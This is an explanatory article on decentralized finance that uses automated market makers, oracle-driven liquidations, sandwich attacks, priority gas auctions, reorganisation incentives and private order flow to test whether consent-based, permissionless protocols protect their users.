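# How Strategic Agents Exploit Voluntary, Open Protocols: Evidence from Decentralized Finance and What It Implies for AI Agents

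## How open financial protocols work and what their users agree to

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is a set of financial services that run as programs on a public blockchain, without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain, checking each other's work. DeFi users trade, lend and borrow digital assets, and hold tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. DeFi developed mostly on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can publish a program and anyone else can run it.

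A survey by Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) put the assets in these services at around $700 million at the start of 2020, and its revised edition gives more than $150 billion for April 2022. A separate survey of attacks by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) counted 181 incidents between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. In many of these incidents, someone took other users' money without breaking in, by using a service in a way that its rules allowed but those users had not expected.

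Werner and colleagues write that DeFi, in its ideal form, is non-custodial (participants keep control of their funds), permissionless (no third party can block anyone), openly auditable and composable. A permissionless protocol is a set of published rules, run by software, that anyone may use without approval. A consent-based protocol moves a party's assets only under a signature or deposit that the party gave voluntarily. Most DeFi services are both, which appears to leave little room for abuse because people choose whether to join and must agree before their assets move.

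### From a signature to a block

A user controls an account through a private key, a secret number that lets its holder sign messages. Other computers can verify the signature without learning the key. Assets leave the account only if the holder signed for the transfer, either at that moment or by granting a standing permission earlier.

Open financial protocols are built from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them according to their code. A contract never starts anything by itself. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) models this with user accounts that initiate transactions and contract accounts that only react to them. A transaction is a signed instruction, such as "call this function of this contract with these inputs". The contract may then call other contracts.

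After a user signs a transaction, their software broadcasts it to the network, where it waits in the mempool, the pool of submitted transactions not yet in a block. Transactions in the mempool are often publicly visible. A block producer chooses which transactions enter the next block and in what order, partly based on the fees that senders offer. (Older papers call block producers "miners"; on Ethereum, validators have since replaced miners.) The network's computers then run the transactions in that order and update the record.

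Other people's transactions may run after a user signs a transaction but before it executes, so the blockchain's state at execution may differ from what the user saw on the screen. Block producers can also insert, omit and reorder transactions within the limits of the protocol, as Zhou and colleagues note. The profit available from doing so is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

Transactions are also atomic, meaning that either all the actions in a transaction take effect or none do. Suppose a trader uses one transaction to exchange token A for B in one contract and B for C in another. If the second exchange fails, the network undoes the first, and the trader loses only the fee for the attempt. This makes it much safer to combine contracts. It also makes flash loans possible, which are loans without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction.

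Any contract can call any other, a property DeFi developers refer to as composability. For example, a lending service can read an exchange's prices without the exchange's author approving it or even knowing about it.

### Pools that set their own prices

An ordinary stock exchange matches buyers with sellers through a list of open orders. Keeping such a list on a blockchain is expensive, because users pay for storage and computation. Many DeFi exchanges therefore use an automated market maker, a contract that trades from a pool of two assets at a price set by a formula. Liquidity providers deposit both assets into the pool and share the fees traders pay.

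The best-known formula is the constant-product rule, which the exchange Uniswap made popular. If a pool holds x units of one asset and y units of another, every trade must leave their product unchanged:

x × y = k

The price of the first asset in terms of the second is the ratio of the reserves, y / x. *A Microstructure Analysis of Coupling in CFMMs* (2025) describes this design as among the most studied of its kind, and it is simple enough to work through an example by hand.

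Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and 200,000 dollar tokens. The product k is 20 million and the price is 2,000 dollars per ether. If a buyer takes 10 ether, 90 remain, so the dollar side must rise to 20,000,000 / 90, or about 222,222. The buyer therefore pays about 22,222 dollars, or 2,222 per ether, compared with the price of 2,000 before the trade. The ratio of the reserves then gives a new price of about 2,469.

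| Pool before the trade | Ether bought | Total paid | Average price | Pool price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ether, 200,000 dollars | 1 | 2,020 | 2,020 | 2,041 |
| 100 ether, 200,000 dollars | 10 | 22,222 | 2,222 | 2,469 |
| 1,000 ether, 2,000,000 dollars | 10 | 20,202 | 2,020 | 2,041 |

How much a purchase raises the price depends on its size relative to the pool. Someone who buys an amount a from a reserve of x pays an average price of y / (x − a), and the price after the purchase is k / (x − a)². Both prices rise faster and faster as a approaches x, and no payment is large enough to buy the last unit.

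Real pools also charge a fee. Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of Uniswap markets*, write the rule with fees as (x − a)(y + γb) = k, where b is the buyer's payment and 1 − γ is the fee rate, so only the fraction γ of the payment counts towards the trade. With a fee of 0.3 percent, the buyer of 10 ether would pay 22,289 dollars, and the extra 67 dollars would stay in the pool for the liquidity providers.

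The pool has no information about prices elsewhere, so it relies on arbitrageurs to keep its price in line with other markets. Arbitrageurs are traders who buy an asset in one market and sell it in another where it costs more. If ether still sells for 2,000 dollars on other exchanges, an arbitrageur can buy 10 there for 20,000 dollars and sell them to the pool for 22,222. Leaving fees aside, this returns the pool to its starting point and earns the arbitrageur 2,222 dollars, the same amount the first buyer paid above the outside price. Angeris and colleagues proved that if arbitrageurs take every such opportunity, the pool's price stays within a factor of γ of the outside market price. With a fee of 0.3 percent and an outside price of 2,000 dollars, the pool's price stays between 1,994 and 2,006 dollars.

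All of this is by design. Still, the next trader gained what the first one lost, and the order of transactions determined who traded next.

### Loans, liquidation and outside prices

A DeFi lending service cannot check a borrower's income or sue a defaulter, whose name it may not even know, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. For example, someone might deposit ether worth $15,000 and borrow $10,000 in dollar tokens. If the ether's value falls below a threshold set by the protocol, say $12,000, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. If the discount works out at 5 percent of the debt, the liquidator pays $10,000 and receives ether worth $10,500, and the borrower keeps the remaining ether. The discount gives someone a reason to send the liquidation transaction, which the contract cannot start on its own.

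The contract needs a price to determine when a loan has crossed the threshold. *SoK* (2024), a later survey with the same short title, points out that automated market makers can run without any market information, while lending services and stablecoins backed by cryptocurrency cannot. They depend on an oracle, a mechanism that supplies information from outside the contract, most often a price. Some oracles are companies or groups that report prices from ordinary exchanges. Others read the price from an automated market maker on the same blockchain, which removes the need to trust a reporter but makes the lending service depend on a price that any large trade can move.

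Werner and colleagues describe the difficulty formally. A contract can read facts on the blockchain, such as who owns what, but it has only an on-chain estimate of facts outside it. Its designers intend certain properties to hold, for example that every loan has enough collateral at the true price, but the code can guarantee this only at the reported price. As long as the two prices agree, the code guarantees what the designers intended.

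In November 2020, Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, traded as high as $1.30 for about 20 minutes on Coinbase Pro, a large conventional exchange. The oracle of the lending service Compound drew partly on Coinbase's prices and reported $1.23. People who had borrowed Dai suddenly appeared to owe almost a quarter more than before, and liquidators took collateral worth about $89 million. Werner and colleagues put the affected borrowers' losses at 23 percent from the distorted price plus 5 percent from the liquidators' discount, and call the liquidations "arguably wrongful". But the contracts had run as coded, and every borrower had accepted liquidation as a term of the loan.

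### The case for voluntary and verifiable rules

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) contains the fullest statement of the view that such rules protect people, though the book covers much more than finance. It updates a work that Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller first published online through the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. The book is about how parties with very different goals can live together. These parties include people, institutions and, Duettmann expects, a growing number of software agents.

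Duettmann argues that nobody can decide what is good for everyone, because values differ and some future participants may have artificial minds whose wishes are alien to humans. But people tend to agree only to moves they expect to benefit from. Duettmann therefore argues that voluntary interactions gradually lead civilization toward what economists call Pareto-preferred moves, which make at least one party better off and none worse off. This claim is explicitly a rule of thumb. It appeals to system designers because it doesn't require them to know what any participant wants.

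Strangers who want to trade may still hold back, because whoever performs first may get nothing in return. Foresight Institute's chapter *5. IMPROVE COOPERATION* observes that legal enforcement is expensive and that most commercial disputes are too small to take to court. People therefore keep complex deals for partners they already trust. Smart contracts, an idea the chapter traces to Nick Szabo in 1996, offer a substitute. The parties place their assets in escrow with a program that releases them only according to the agreed terms. Szabo's example was the vending machine, which holds both the drink and the coin before it releases either, so the seller never has to chase the buyer for payment. Such a contract is a commitment device, a mechanism that binds an agent in advance to an action in a way that others can rely on.

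Anyone can also read the rules of a blockchain contract before depositing anything. Many computers that do not trust one another check that the contract follows those rules, so no clerk can make an exception. Foresight Institute contrasts this openness with large internet companies, which can close a person's account under vague terms and for undisclosed reasons. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) remarks that customers of traditional finance are typically unaware of the rules and agreements behind their assets, whereas DeFi claims to offer transparency and control.

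Proponents of this view are more cautious than its slogans suggest. Foresight Institute predicts that the first smart contracts will produce results that none of their parties foresaw or would have chosen, and expects people to learn from the failures and reuse the designs that survive. The same chapter recommends "split contracts", in which arbitrators chosen in advance can overrule the automated part if a party disputes it. The exchanges and lending services described above generally have no such arbitrator. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, adds that new cooperative arrangements create their own problems and reward people in unforeseen ways. The claims have also softened over time. The original book's summary, Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW*, said that blockchain "makes institutions incorruptible" and that smart contracts democratize the right of contract. The 2024 summary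 drops the first claim and changes the second to "might democratize".

### What the argument needs to be true

Consent is evidence of benefit only under certain conditions.

The parties to a deal must foresee its outcome, because their expectation of gain is only as reliable as their forecast. Public code helps users who can read it, but Zhou and colleagues observe that users often do not, or cannot, inspect a contract before they hand over assets, and that their understanding may come mostly from marketing. Even for experts, predicting the result of a transaction is hard, because it depends on the other contracts the transaction touches and on what other people do to them.

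Outsiders must not be able to change the conditions between the agreement and its execution. The vending machine is a persuasive example partly because nobody can reprice the drink once the coin has gone in. In a pool governed by the constant-product rule, anyone can change the price of a pending trade by trading first. In some protocols, the operators can also upgrade the code, or the holders of voting tokens can change its settings, after users have made their deposits. In a footnote, Foresight Institute concedes that miners have opportunities to get ahead of other people's transactions, but argues that competition among miners limits the damage because no message can stay blocked for long. This argument addresses censorship, but it offers little to a trader whose order arrives promptly, just behind someone else's.

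A Pareto-preferred move, by definition, leaves no one worse off, including third parties, but a contract has the consent only of those who sign it. Bartoletti and colleagues give an example. Someone publishes a contract for bets on the future price of a token, and the contract reads that price from an automated market maker. A wealthy participant places a bet, then trades heavily in the market maker's pool until the price reaches a level that wins the bet. The trade is a voluntary exchange with a pool that is open to everyone, but the person who loses is on the other side of the bet, in a separate contract, and had no say in the trade.

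As a remedy, they propose a formal test for new contracts called MEV non-interference. It compares the largest loss an adversary could inflict on a contract by dealing with that contract alone to the largest loss possible if the adversary could also use everything else on the blockchain. The contract passes if the two are equal. The betting contract fails. A contract that openly gives its whole balance to the first person who asks passes, because its loss is intentional and does not depend on other programs. The test thus separates a bad deal that is visible in the contract's own terms from one that arises only in combination with other programs, but it does not assess whether the terms are fair.

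### What a signature authorises

In everyday life, people who agree to a transaction can usually expect a decent result. A shopper who pays a marked price, for example, knows what will change hands. On a blockchain, agreeing to a transaction gives less assurance of a decent result, because the signer sets only limits and circumstances determine the outcome within them.

The buyer of 10 ether sees a cost of 22,222 dollars on the screen. Because other trades may arrive first, the buyer also sets a slippage tolerance, which determines the worst price the buyer agrees to accept when signing the trade. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the most the buyer can pay is 22,444 dollars. If another customer, with no ill intent, buys 0.4 ether from the same pool first, the reserves shift and the 10 ether cost 22,411 dollars. The transaction still goes through, and the buyer pays 189 dollars more than the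 screen showed. If the other customer had bought a whole ether, the cost would have been 22,699 dollars and the transaction would have failed.

The buyer expected to pay about 22,222 dollars but signed an order authorising any payment up to 22,444, and would have described the tolerance as protection against bad luck. The contract enforces the limit but does not record the expected payment. A third party who sees the order waiting in the mempool can exploit the difference by buying just before it and selling just after, which is known as a sandwich attack.

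The Compound borrowers were in a comparable position. They had authorised liquidation whenever the reported value of their collateral fell too low relative to their debt, and they expected the reported value to track the market. People who say "code is law" hold that the authorisation is the whole agreement and that expectations not written into the code have no standing. Their opponents reply that nobody who understood those terms would deposit money on them. The dispute is partly about how well users could have foreseen the result, which is a factual question, and partly about whether the person who signed or the person who arranged the surprise should bear the loss.

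### Economic exploits, technical exploits and stolen keys

DeFi losses that get similar headlines can have very different causes. In an economic exploit, such as the manipulated bet, every program runs as written, but someone profits at others' expense by shaping the conditions under which it runs. In a technical exploit, someone profits from a coding error that lets a program do what its developers did not intend. In one well-known type, a contract pays out a withdrawal before recording it, so an attacker can withdraw the same balance several times. In key theft, the thief obtains a private key, by deception or by breaking into a computer, and signs transactions as the owner would. This requires no flaw in any contract.

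Key theft violates consent because the owner never agreed to the transaction. A technical exploit violates the protocol's published intention, though someone defending the exploit can argue that the published code permitted it. An economic exploit may follow the code and use only valid signatures, so correct programs and well-guarded keys do not prevent it. It is therefore the hardest of the three to reconcile with the view that voluntary, verifiable rules protect their users, and it is the main subject of what follows.

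Economic exploits are sometimes hard to distinguish from technical ones. If a lending contract takes its price from a small pool whose price anyone can move, engineers may disagree about whether that is a bug or a poor design choice. A workable test is to call an exploit economic if a flawless implementation of the same design would also have lost the money. Werner and colleagues instead call an exploit technical if the attacker can carry it out atomically, and so without risk, and economic if it takes place over time and might fail. They therefore class sandwich attacks as technical, whereas by the definitions here they are economic.

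Incident records give a rough idea of how common each cause is. Zhou and colleagues traced 42 percent of their 181 incidents to flaws in contract code and 40 percent to protocol design, a group that they say may resemble financial market manipulation more than a traditional security flaw. Supporting services and the people who run them were involved in 30 percent, including the 12 percent that involved compromised keys or wallets. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one incident can have several causes. *DeFiScreener* (2026), a more recent study, similarly sorts 573 incidents under two broad headings, faulty contract logic and manipulation of prices and oracles.

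Such counts probably understate economic exploits. Zhou and colleagues drew their cases from three public databases of attacks and included profits from transaction ordering only where one of those databases listed them. The databases list a $30 million theft but usually omit small losses like that of the buyer who paid $189 too much, who may never notice.

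## Profiting from the order of transactions

The buyer in the earlier example paid 189 dollars more than the screen showed because another customer happened to trade first. On Ethereum, many traders deliberately get ahead of others. They use bots, programs that watch the mempool for pending trades and pay for a particular place in the next block.

They profit because each trade with an automated market maker changes the price of the next. If one person buys a token while another sells it, each does better by going after the other. Nobody gains from changing the order of simple payments, such as one person paying a friend and a stranger paying a shop.

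### Who decides the order

Until September 2022, miners competed in a computational race to add each block to Ethereum. Since then, the protocol has picked a validator at random every twelve seconds as the block producer. Validators are people or firms that deposit ether, which they can lose if they break certain rules.

Most validators propose blocks assembled by specialist firms called builders. Builders bid for validators to propose their blocks, mainly through MEV-Boost, a program from the company Flashbots. They accept transactions from searchers, who run the bots. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, found that builders produced 91 percent of blocks between January 2024 and April 2025. Two builders now produce nearly 80 percent.

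Mizrach and Yoshida also tested whether builders place transactions in the order they arrive. On 1 October 2024, a transaction's arrival time had no statistically significant effect on its place in the block. Transactions with higher fees and trades on decentralized exchanges tended to appear earlier in the block. Nearly all US stock exchanges, by contrast, rank orders by price and then by time of arrival.

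A planned upgrade, Glamsterdam, would write the auction between builders and validators into Ethereum's rules, though builders would still choose the order of transactions. Developers have scheduled a trial on a test network for 15 December 2026 but have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

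### Trading before, after and around someone else

Front-running means seeing a pending transaction and getting one's own executed before it. A front-runner may copy someone's profitable transaction and take the profit, or buy a token that someone else is about to buy, which makes that person pay a higher price.

Back-running means trading immediately after someone else. It cannot worsen the earlier trader's price, because that trade has already gone through. Most back-running is arbitrage, like the sale in the earlier example that earned 2,222 dollars after the purchase of 10 ether. The buyer would have overpaid by the same amount without the arbitrage.

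Arbitrageurs also front-run each other. When two spot the same price gap, the faster one trades first, and the slower one loses the opportunity and perhaps a transaction fee. This does not worsen the price that ordinary traders in the pool get.

In a sandwich attack, the same party front-runs and back-runs a victim's transaction. Unlike the arbitrageur, the attacker causes part of the price movement it profits from, at the victim's expense.

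### A sandwich on 10 May 2025

Mizrach and Yoshida describe one such attack using data from EigenPhi, a firm that analyses blockchain trades. A trader offered 0.83 ether for a token named RATO on Uniswap. Three consecutive transactions in the same block then traded with the same pool.

| Place in block | Party | Paid | Received | Ether per million RATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Attacker | 1.587 ether | 319.5 million RATO | 0.00497 |
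| 11 | Trader | 0.83 ether | 157.4 million RATO | 0.00527 |
| 12 | Attacker | 319.5 million RATO | 1.642 ether | 0.00514 |

The attacker sold exactly as many tokens as it had bought, for just over 0.054 ether (about $128) more than it had paid. Mizrach and Yoshida calculate that without the attack, the trader would have received 167.1 million tokens, almost 10 million more than it did.

That figure slightly understates the loss. It matches the attacker's average price applied to the trader's 0.83 ether, but the attacker's larger order pushed up its own average price. All three trades fit the constant-product rule with a 0.3 percent fee if the pool started with about 39 ether and 8.19 billion RATO. In that pool, the trader's order alone would have bought about 170.3 million tokens. The trader received 12.9 million fewer, a loss of roughly 0.064 ether, or $150.

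The attacker kept very little of this money. It paid the builder a fee of 0.0527 ether on its closing sale, and EigenPhi estimates its net profit at $4.32. Most of the rest went to the pool's liquidity providers as trading fees on the attacker's two extra trades.

### The limit of consent

The trader's slippage tolerance set a minimum number of tokens to receive. The trade went through at 157.4 million tokens, so the minimum must have been no higher than that. The trader had therefore accepted a shortfall of at least 5.8 percent from the 167.1 million that Mizrach and Yoshida calculate, or at least 7.6 percent from 170.3 million.

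The trader consented in a formal sense, since every signature was valid and each party received at least what it had signed for. But the contract could not distinguish a price that had moved by chance from one that someone had moved after reading the order.

With a stricter tolerance of 1 percent, the attacker's purchase would have made the trader's order fail, and no front-runner could have cost the trader more than about 0.008 ether, or $20. But strict limits also make more trades fail because of ordinary price movements, and the sender still pays a fee for a failed attempt that enters a block. A generous limit is an understandable choice in a pool as small as this one, where the trader's own order would have raised the price by about 4 percent.

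Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, model an attacker's profit as a function of the victim's trade size, the depth of the pool and the slippage limit. A large order in a shallow pool with a loose limit is the most profitable to attack. The trader controls the size and the limit, but may not know how much risk a given combination carries.

Stock market regulators treat similar conduct more harshly. In 2004, US regulators fined the main market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange more than $240 million for trading ahead of customers' orders. The comparison is less direct because those firms handled the orders and had privileged access to them, while a searcher on Ethereum reads a public mempool and has no client relationship with the trader. The economic effect is much the same, though, because someone who knows about an order trades first and the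 person who placed it gets a worse price.

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, followed 36,205 Ethereum users after their first sandwich attack in the public mempool. Of these, 34,102 were active again within 60 days, many of them on the same day. Mancino and Rezzoli consider two explanations, that users were unaware of the losses or that they had come to expect them. Transaction records don't show which explanation applies, but neither suggests that users had agreed to the loss beyond signing a trade with a price limit.

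### The bidding wars in *Flash Boys 2.0*

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues introduced the concept of MEV in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). They modified Ethereum's software on six computers around the world and spent nine months recording the unconfirmed transactions of suspected arbitrage bots. They needed these recordings because the blockchain keeps only the transactions that enter a block, not the bids that came before them.

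Daian and colleagues measured a deliberately narrow kind of profit, which they call pure revenue. In a pure revenue transaction, a bot makes several trades atomically, so it risks only its fee, and it ends up with a gain in every asset it traded. They found more than $6 million of such revenue. This is a lower bound because they covered only some exchanges and left out riskier strategies, including sandwiches.

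One case shows how bots competed for this money. On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy a token named Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token from another open order and sell it to this buyer, for revenue of about 0.79 ether, then worth $267. Two bots competed for the trade by repeatedly replacing their transactions with ones that offered higher fees, making 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds. The winning bid came after about five seconds and offered more than five times the opening fee rate, but the fee was still only about $5. The loser's transaction also entered the block, where it failed and cost its sender a smaller fee.

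Daian and colleagues call these contests priority gas auctions, after "gas", Ethereum's unit of computation. They model one as a game between two bots. Each bot sees the other's bids only after a short delay, the next block may arrive at any moment, and the loser pays part of its bid. A bot that raises its bid must do so by at least a minimum amount, which was 12.5 percent in the most common Ethereum software at the time.

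Every raise reduces what the winner keeps, so both bots would gain from bidding slowly. In the model, they can do so without communicating, by taking turns to make the smallest permitted raise. If one raises too early or by too much, the other immediately bids the full value of the prize, which leaves nothing to win. With raises of 12.5 percent, the miner would collect the entire prize after 17 rounds. Daian and colleagues prove that, at the speeds they measured on Ethereum, waiting for one's turn earns more than jumping ahead in every round before that. The arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither bot gains by changing its strategy alone.

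The bots' behaviour partly fits the model. Over time, their typical raises converged on 12.5 percent, with some at 15 percent, and winners kept a median of 65 percent of each opportunity's value. But a bot built only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also choose the minimum raise, a strategy the paper describes, so the data don't establish whether the threat of punishment caused the restrained bidding. Daian and colleagues say only that the bots were moving towards cooperation.

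### A reason to rewrite history

Bots paid miners for priority, but a miner could instead insert its own arbitrage transaction ahead of theirs and still collect the fees from their failed attempts. Daian and colleagues therefore define MEV, originally short for miner extractable value, as the total that miners could extract by manipulating transactions over a given period. The period may span several blocks, including blocks that already exist.

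Under proof of work, which Ethereum used until 2022, miners extended the chain by solving computational puzzles. When two miners produced competing blocks, the network followed the branch with more computational work and dropped the other. Replacing one branch with another in this way is called a reorganisation, or reorg. Short reorgs happened regularly by accident because blocks take time to travel across the network.

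Normally a miner earned most by building on the latest block. But if that block contained a valuable enough opportunity, a miner could earn more by replacing the block and taking the opportunity. Daian and colleagues found a block with an arbitrage trade worth 101.6 ether that an error in an exchange's pricing formula had made possible. The standard reward for the block was 3 ether, and ordinary transaction fees added 0.022. A miner could have tried to replace the block, leaving some of the money for other miners to attract them to the new branch. This is called an undercutting attack, and earlier researchers had studied it as a problem Bitcoin might face in the distant future.

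*Flash Boys 2.0* also describes the time-bandit attack, in which a miner rewrites a longer stretch of the blockchain's history. Suppose people trade $1 million of a token at $1 over a day, and its price then rises to $3. A miner who rewrites that day can take the buyer's side of every trade and gain $2 million. In March 2019, outpacing the rest of Ethereum for 24 hours would have cost about $1.78 million, according to a website that tracked the price of rented computing power, so the attack would have made roughly $220,000.

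If the profit from other people's trades gave someone a reason to undo settled transactions, everyone who relies on the ledger would bear the consequences, including people who had never used an exchange. A shop might ship goods after receiving a payment, then find that the payment no longer existed.

The calculation gives a rough estimate of the incentive to attack. It assumes that the attacker could rent that much computing power and sell the tokens afterwards without moving their price. Daian and colleagues also compare the cost of attacking for a month with the $1.5 billion traded on decentralized exchanges in a month, but a thief could take only part of that value, and they acknowledge that the share is hard to gauge. They found no sign of collusion between bots and miners, since the bots' transactions were spread evenly across mining pools.

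Ethereum users discussed modified software that would let miners accept bribes for short reorgs. In response, Konstantopoulos and Buterin (2021) called such attacks "myopically rational". Miners earned their income in ether, so an attack that damaged trust in Ethereum could cost them more in the long run than it brought in.

### What proof of stake changed

In September 2022, Ethereum moved to proof of stake, in which validators vote on blocks in proportion to the ether they have deposited. Konstantopoulos and Buterin had argued that this would make it much harder to rewrite blocks for profit. A miner with a small share of the computing power could always try to replace one block and would sometimes succeed. Under proof of stake, about one thirty-second of all validators, chosen by a shuffle, vote on each block. At the time of their article, this meant 6,125 voters per block. Even a group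 with 47 percent of all validators would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of holding a majority of a given block's voters.

They illustrate the change with invented payoffs for someone who runs reorg software.

| | Others are honest | Many others also run it |
|---|---|---|
| Miner under proof of work | +1 | +5 |
| Validator under proof of stake | 0 | +5 |

A miner can gain by acting alone, so the practice can spread one miner at a time. A validator acting alone gains nothing, but the right-hand column shows that if enough validators joined in, each would profit, just as miners would. Under proof of stake, the practice therefore requires many validators to coordinate, and Konstantopoulos and Buterin accept that a small risk remains.

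Proof of stake also introduced finality, a point after which the network will not replace a block. Reversing a final block would require validators with more than a third of the total stake to break the rules and forfeit their deposits. A day-long time-bandit attack like the one in *Flash Boys 2.0* would now require such a reversal. Saraswat and Nag (2025), in a survey also titled *SoK*, report that finality takes between 12.8 and 19 minutes, and they consider some reorgs possible within that window. An attacker whose turn it is to propose a block can withhold both the block and votes, then release them together later. This can split the other voters so that the blocks proposed in the meantime are discarded.

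Researchers found this weakness before the switch. In *Finalized no. 31*, Ryan (2021) announced for the Ethereum Foundation that a paper had described three serious attacks of this kind and that developers would deploy a simple fix in time. Saraswat and Nag still list the underlying problem among the reasons to replace Ethereum's voting rules. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) notes that users with urgent business act on a transaction as soon as it appears in the chain, without waiting for finality.

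The incentive also remains. According to *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024), validators earn on average over three times as much from the transactions in a block as from the protocol's fixed reward, and occasionally far more. The same paper points out that a validator might not need to replace the previous block if it could stop the previous validator from publishing one. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) identified 14,398 discarded blocks in data that ran to June 2026, but explains that blocks are still discarded generally because they arrive too late to gather enough votes. The switch has made deep rewriting for profit implausible without a very large coalition, but a smaller risk remains in the minutes before finality.

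### How far the defence of MEV goes

Defenders of MEV can point out that some of it comes from providing real services. Automated market makers constantly need arbitrage, as Daian and colleagues themselves note, and lending services depend on liquidations. Whoever does this work expects to be paid, and competition over the order of transactions decides who gets to do it.

Even pure arbitrage harms some traders. The most profitable bot in *Flash Boys 2.0* often made money from traders' typing errors, and some of them left messages on a public website begging for their money back. But anyone could have taken the mistaken orders, and the bot did not make their terms worse.

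Sandwiching does not meet the test of useful arbitrage. The RATO pool's price began at about 0.00476 ether per million tokens. If the trader's order had gone through alone, the price would have ended at 0.00496. With the sandwich, it ended at 0.00495, about 0.3 percent lower. The attacker sold everything it had bought, so its trades conveyed no lasting information about RATO's value. If the trader's purchase had pushed the pool's price away from the outside market's, an arbitrageur would still have had to correct it. The attack's main effect on the trader was a loss of about $150.

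Another defence is that every validator can share in the profits. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) call MEV-Boost critical infrastructure because it gives validators access to MEV without a trusted relationship with builders or searchers. Without it, large operators with their own trading teams might earn more than everyone else and gradually take over the network. In Mizrach and Yoshida's sample, builders' payments made up 41 percent of validators' median daily revenue from those payments and transaction fees combined. The system has had its own problems with trust, however, including the conduct for which US prosecutors later charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno.

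This argument is about how to share MEV among validators, and it does not show that each source of MEV is worth having. The concentration has also moved to block building. Mizrach and Yoshida put it at 3,186 on the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration on which 10,000 means a single firm has the entire market. Mining was at 1,245 in the month before the switch.

Competition does not return the money to the traders who lost it, either. Foresight Institute expected competition among miners to limit the harm from transaction ordering. In October 2024, sandwich attackers paid almost $8 million in fees on their closing trades and kept about $337,000 in net profit. Competition among attackers had therefore passed most of the gains to builders, who use part of such income to bid for validators' blocks.

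Useful and harmful MEV can also be separated, at least in principle. Some services on Ethereum auction the right to back-run a user's trade and return part of the proceeds to the user. According to Heimbach and colleagues, these services reject bids to front-run or sandwich the user, no matter how high the bid. Arbitrage can thus continue without sandwiching, although the distinction has proved difficult to enforce.

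### How common sandwiches are

Sandwich attacks became prominent on Ethereum around 2020. Between October 2022 and September 2024, the attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day, or more than one for every two blocks, according to the EigenPhi data that Mizrach and Yoshida use. Later studies report lower numbers.

| Period | Sandwiches | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2024 | | over 4,400 | Mizrach and Yoshida |
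| October 2024 | 124,946 | 4,031 | Mizrach and Yoshida |
| November and December 2024 | 117,581 | 1,928 | Mancino and Rezzoli |
| July 2023 to June 2026 | 1,786,785 | 1,630 | Heimbach and colleagues |

The last two rows count attacks on transactions in the public mempool, and all three groups use different methods, so the table alone does not prove a decline. Trends within a single dataset are better evidence. Heimbach and colleagues, who cover the longest period, find that daily attacks fell sharply from late 2024. Mancino and Rezzoli's counts, taken before their final checks, also fell, from 86,906 public transactions hit by sandwich attacks in November 2024 to 50,980 in December.

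The totals are less certain than they look, because a bot that trades constantly in both directions will sometimes surround another person's trade by accident. Gogol and colleagues found that most of the apparent sandwiches on rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, were false positives. Heimbach and colleagues try to avoid this error by counting only persistent bots whose sandwiches make up at least a quarter of their trades. Their total rises to 2.74 million if the threshold is a tenth. It falls to 0.76 million if the threshold is a third, mainly because this excludes the largest bot, which made 985,291 attacks.

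Heimbach and colleagues attribute the 1.79 million attacks to 195 bots and put the median profit at around $10 per attack. Almost 99 percent of the attacks made money before fees, which suggests that bots rarely misjudge a trade when they can see their target clearly. Victims' losses are harder to measure. Mizrach and Yoshida calculate losses of $11.34 million for October 2024 by extrapolating from an earlier estimate of 4,500 ether a month for May 2020 to September 2022. This assumes that losses in ether stayed constant for two years.

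A likely reason for the decline is that fewer trades are visible. In Heimbach and colleagues' data, the share of exchange trades that passed through the public mempool fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to below 20 percent by mid-2026. Estimates of the level differ. Mizrach and Yoshida found 98 percent of all transactions in their mempool records, while Mancino and Rezzoli, using a different archive, classed about 32 percent as private in November 2024 and 50 percent by February 2025. Both studies that track the share over time show a move towards private order flow, so the fall in public sandwiches may reflect a change in where people send their trades more than a lower risk for those who still use the public mempool.

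## Attempts to hide transactions from front-runners

The most direct defence against front-running is to keep a trade out of the public mempool, as most exchange trades on Ethereum now do. But someone must still receive the hidden trade to put it into a block, so the user has to trust whoever can see it.

### Who can still see the trade

With private submission, a wallet sends the signed transaction to a service that passes it straight to block builders. Other traders first see it when the block appears. The service and the builders can read it in full, and Ethereum's rules do not stop them from front-running it. Commercial incentives are their main restraint. *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (Vinyas and Janicot, 2025) explains that builders compete for private transactions, so a builder that broke a service's rules and lost access could also lose the contest to build blocks. Relays, which pass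 finished blocks from builders to validators, can also expose trades, as happened in April 2023.

Base and Arbitrum, two large rollups, each have a single sequencer, a server that receives all transactions and decides their order. Outsiders cannot see the sequencer's queue. On Solana and Monad, which have no network-wide mempool, users' software forwards each transaction to the validators who will produce the next few blocks. This design is meant mainly for speed. Tron keeps a public mempool but orders transactions by arrival time, so nobody can buy an earlier place with a higher fee.

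| Protection | Used on | Who sees the pending trade | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private submission | Ethereum | The service and the builders | That they neither exploit nor leak it |
| Order-flow auction | Ethereum | Searchers as well, in part or in full | The operator's control over searchers |
| Single sequencer | Base, Arbitrum | The sequencer | The company that runs it |
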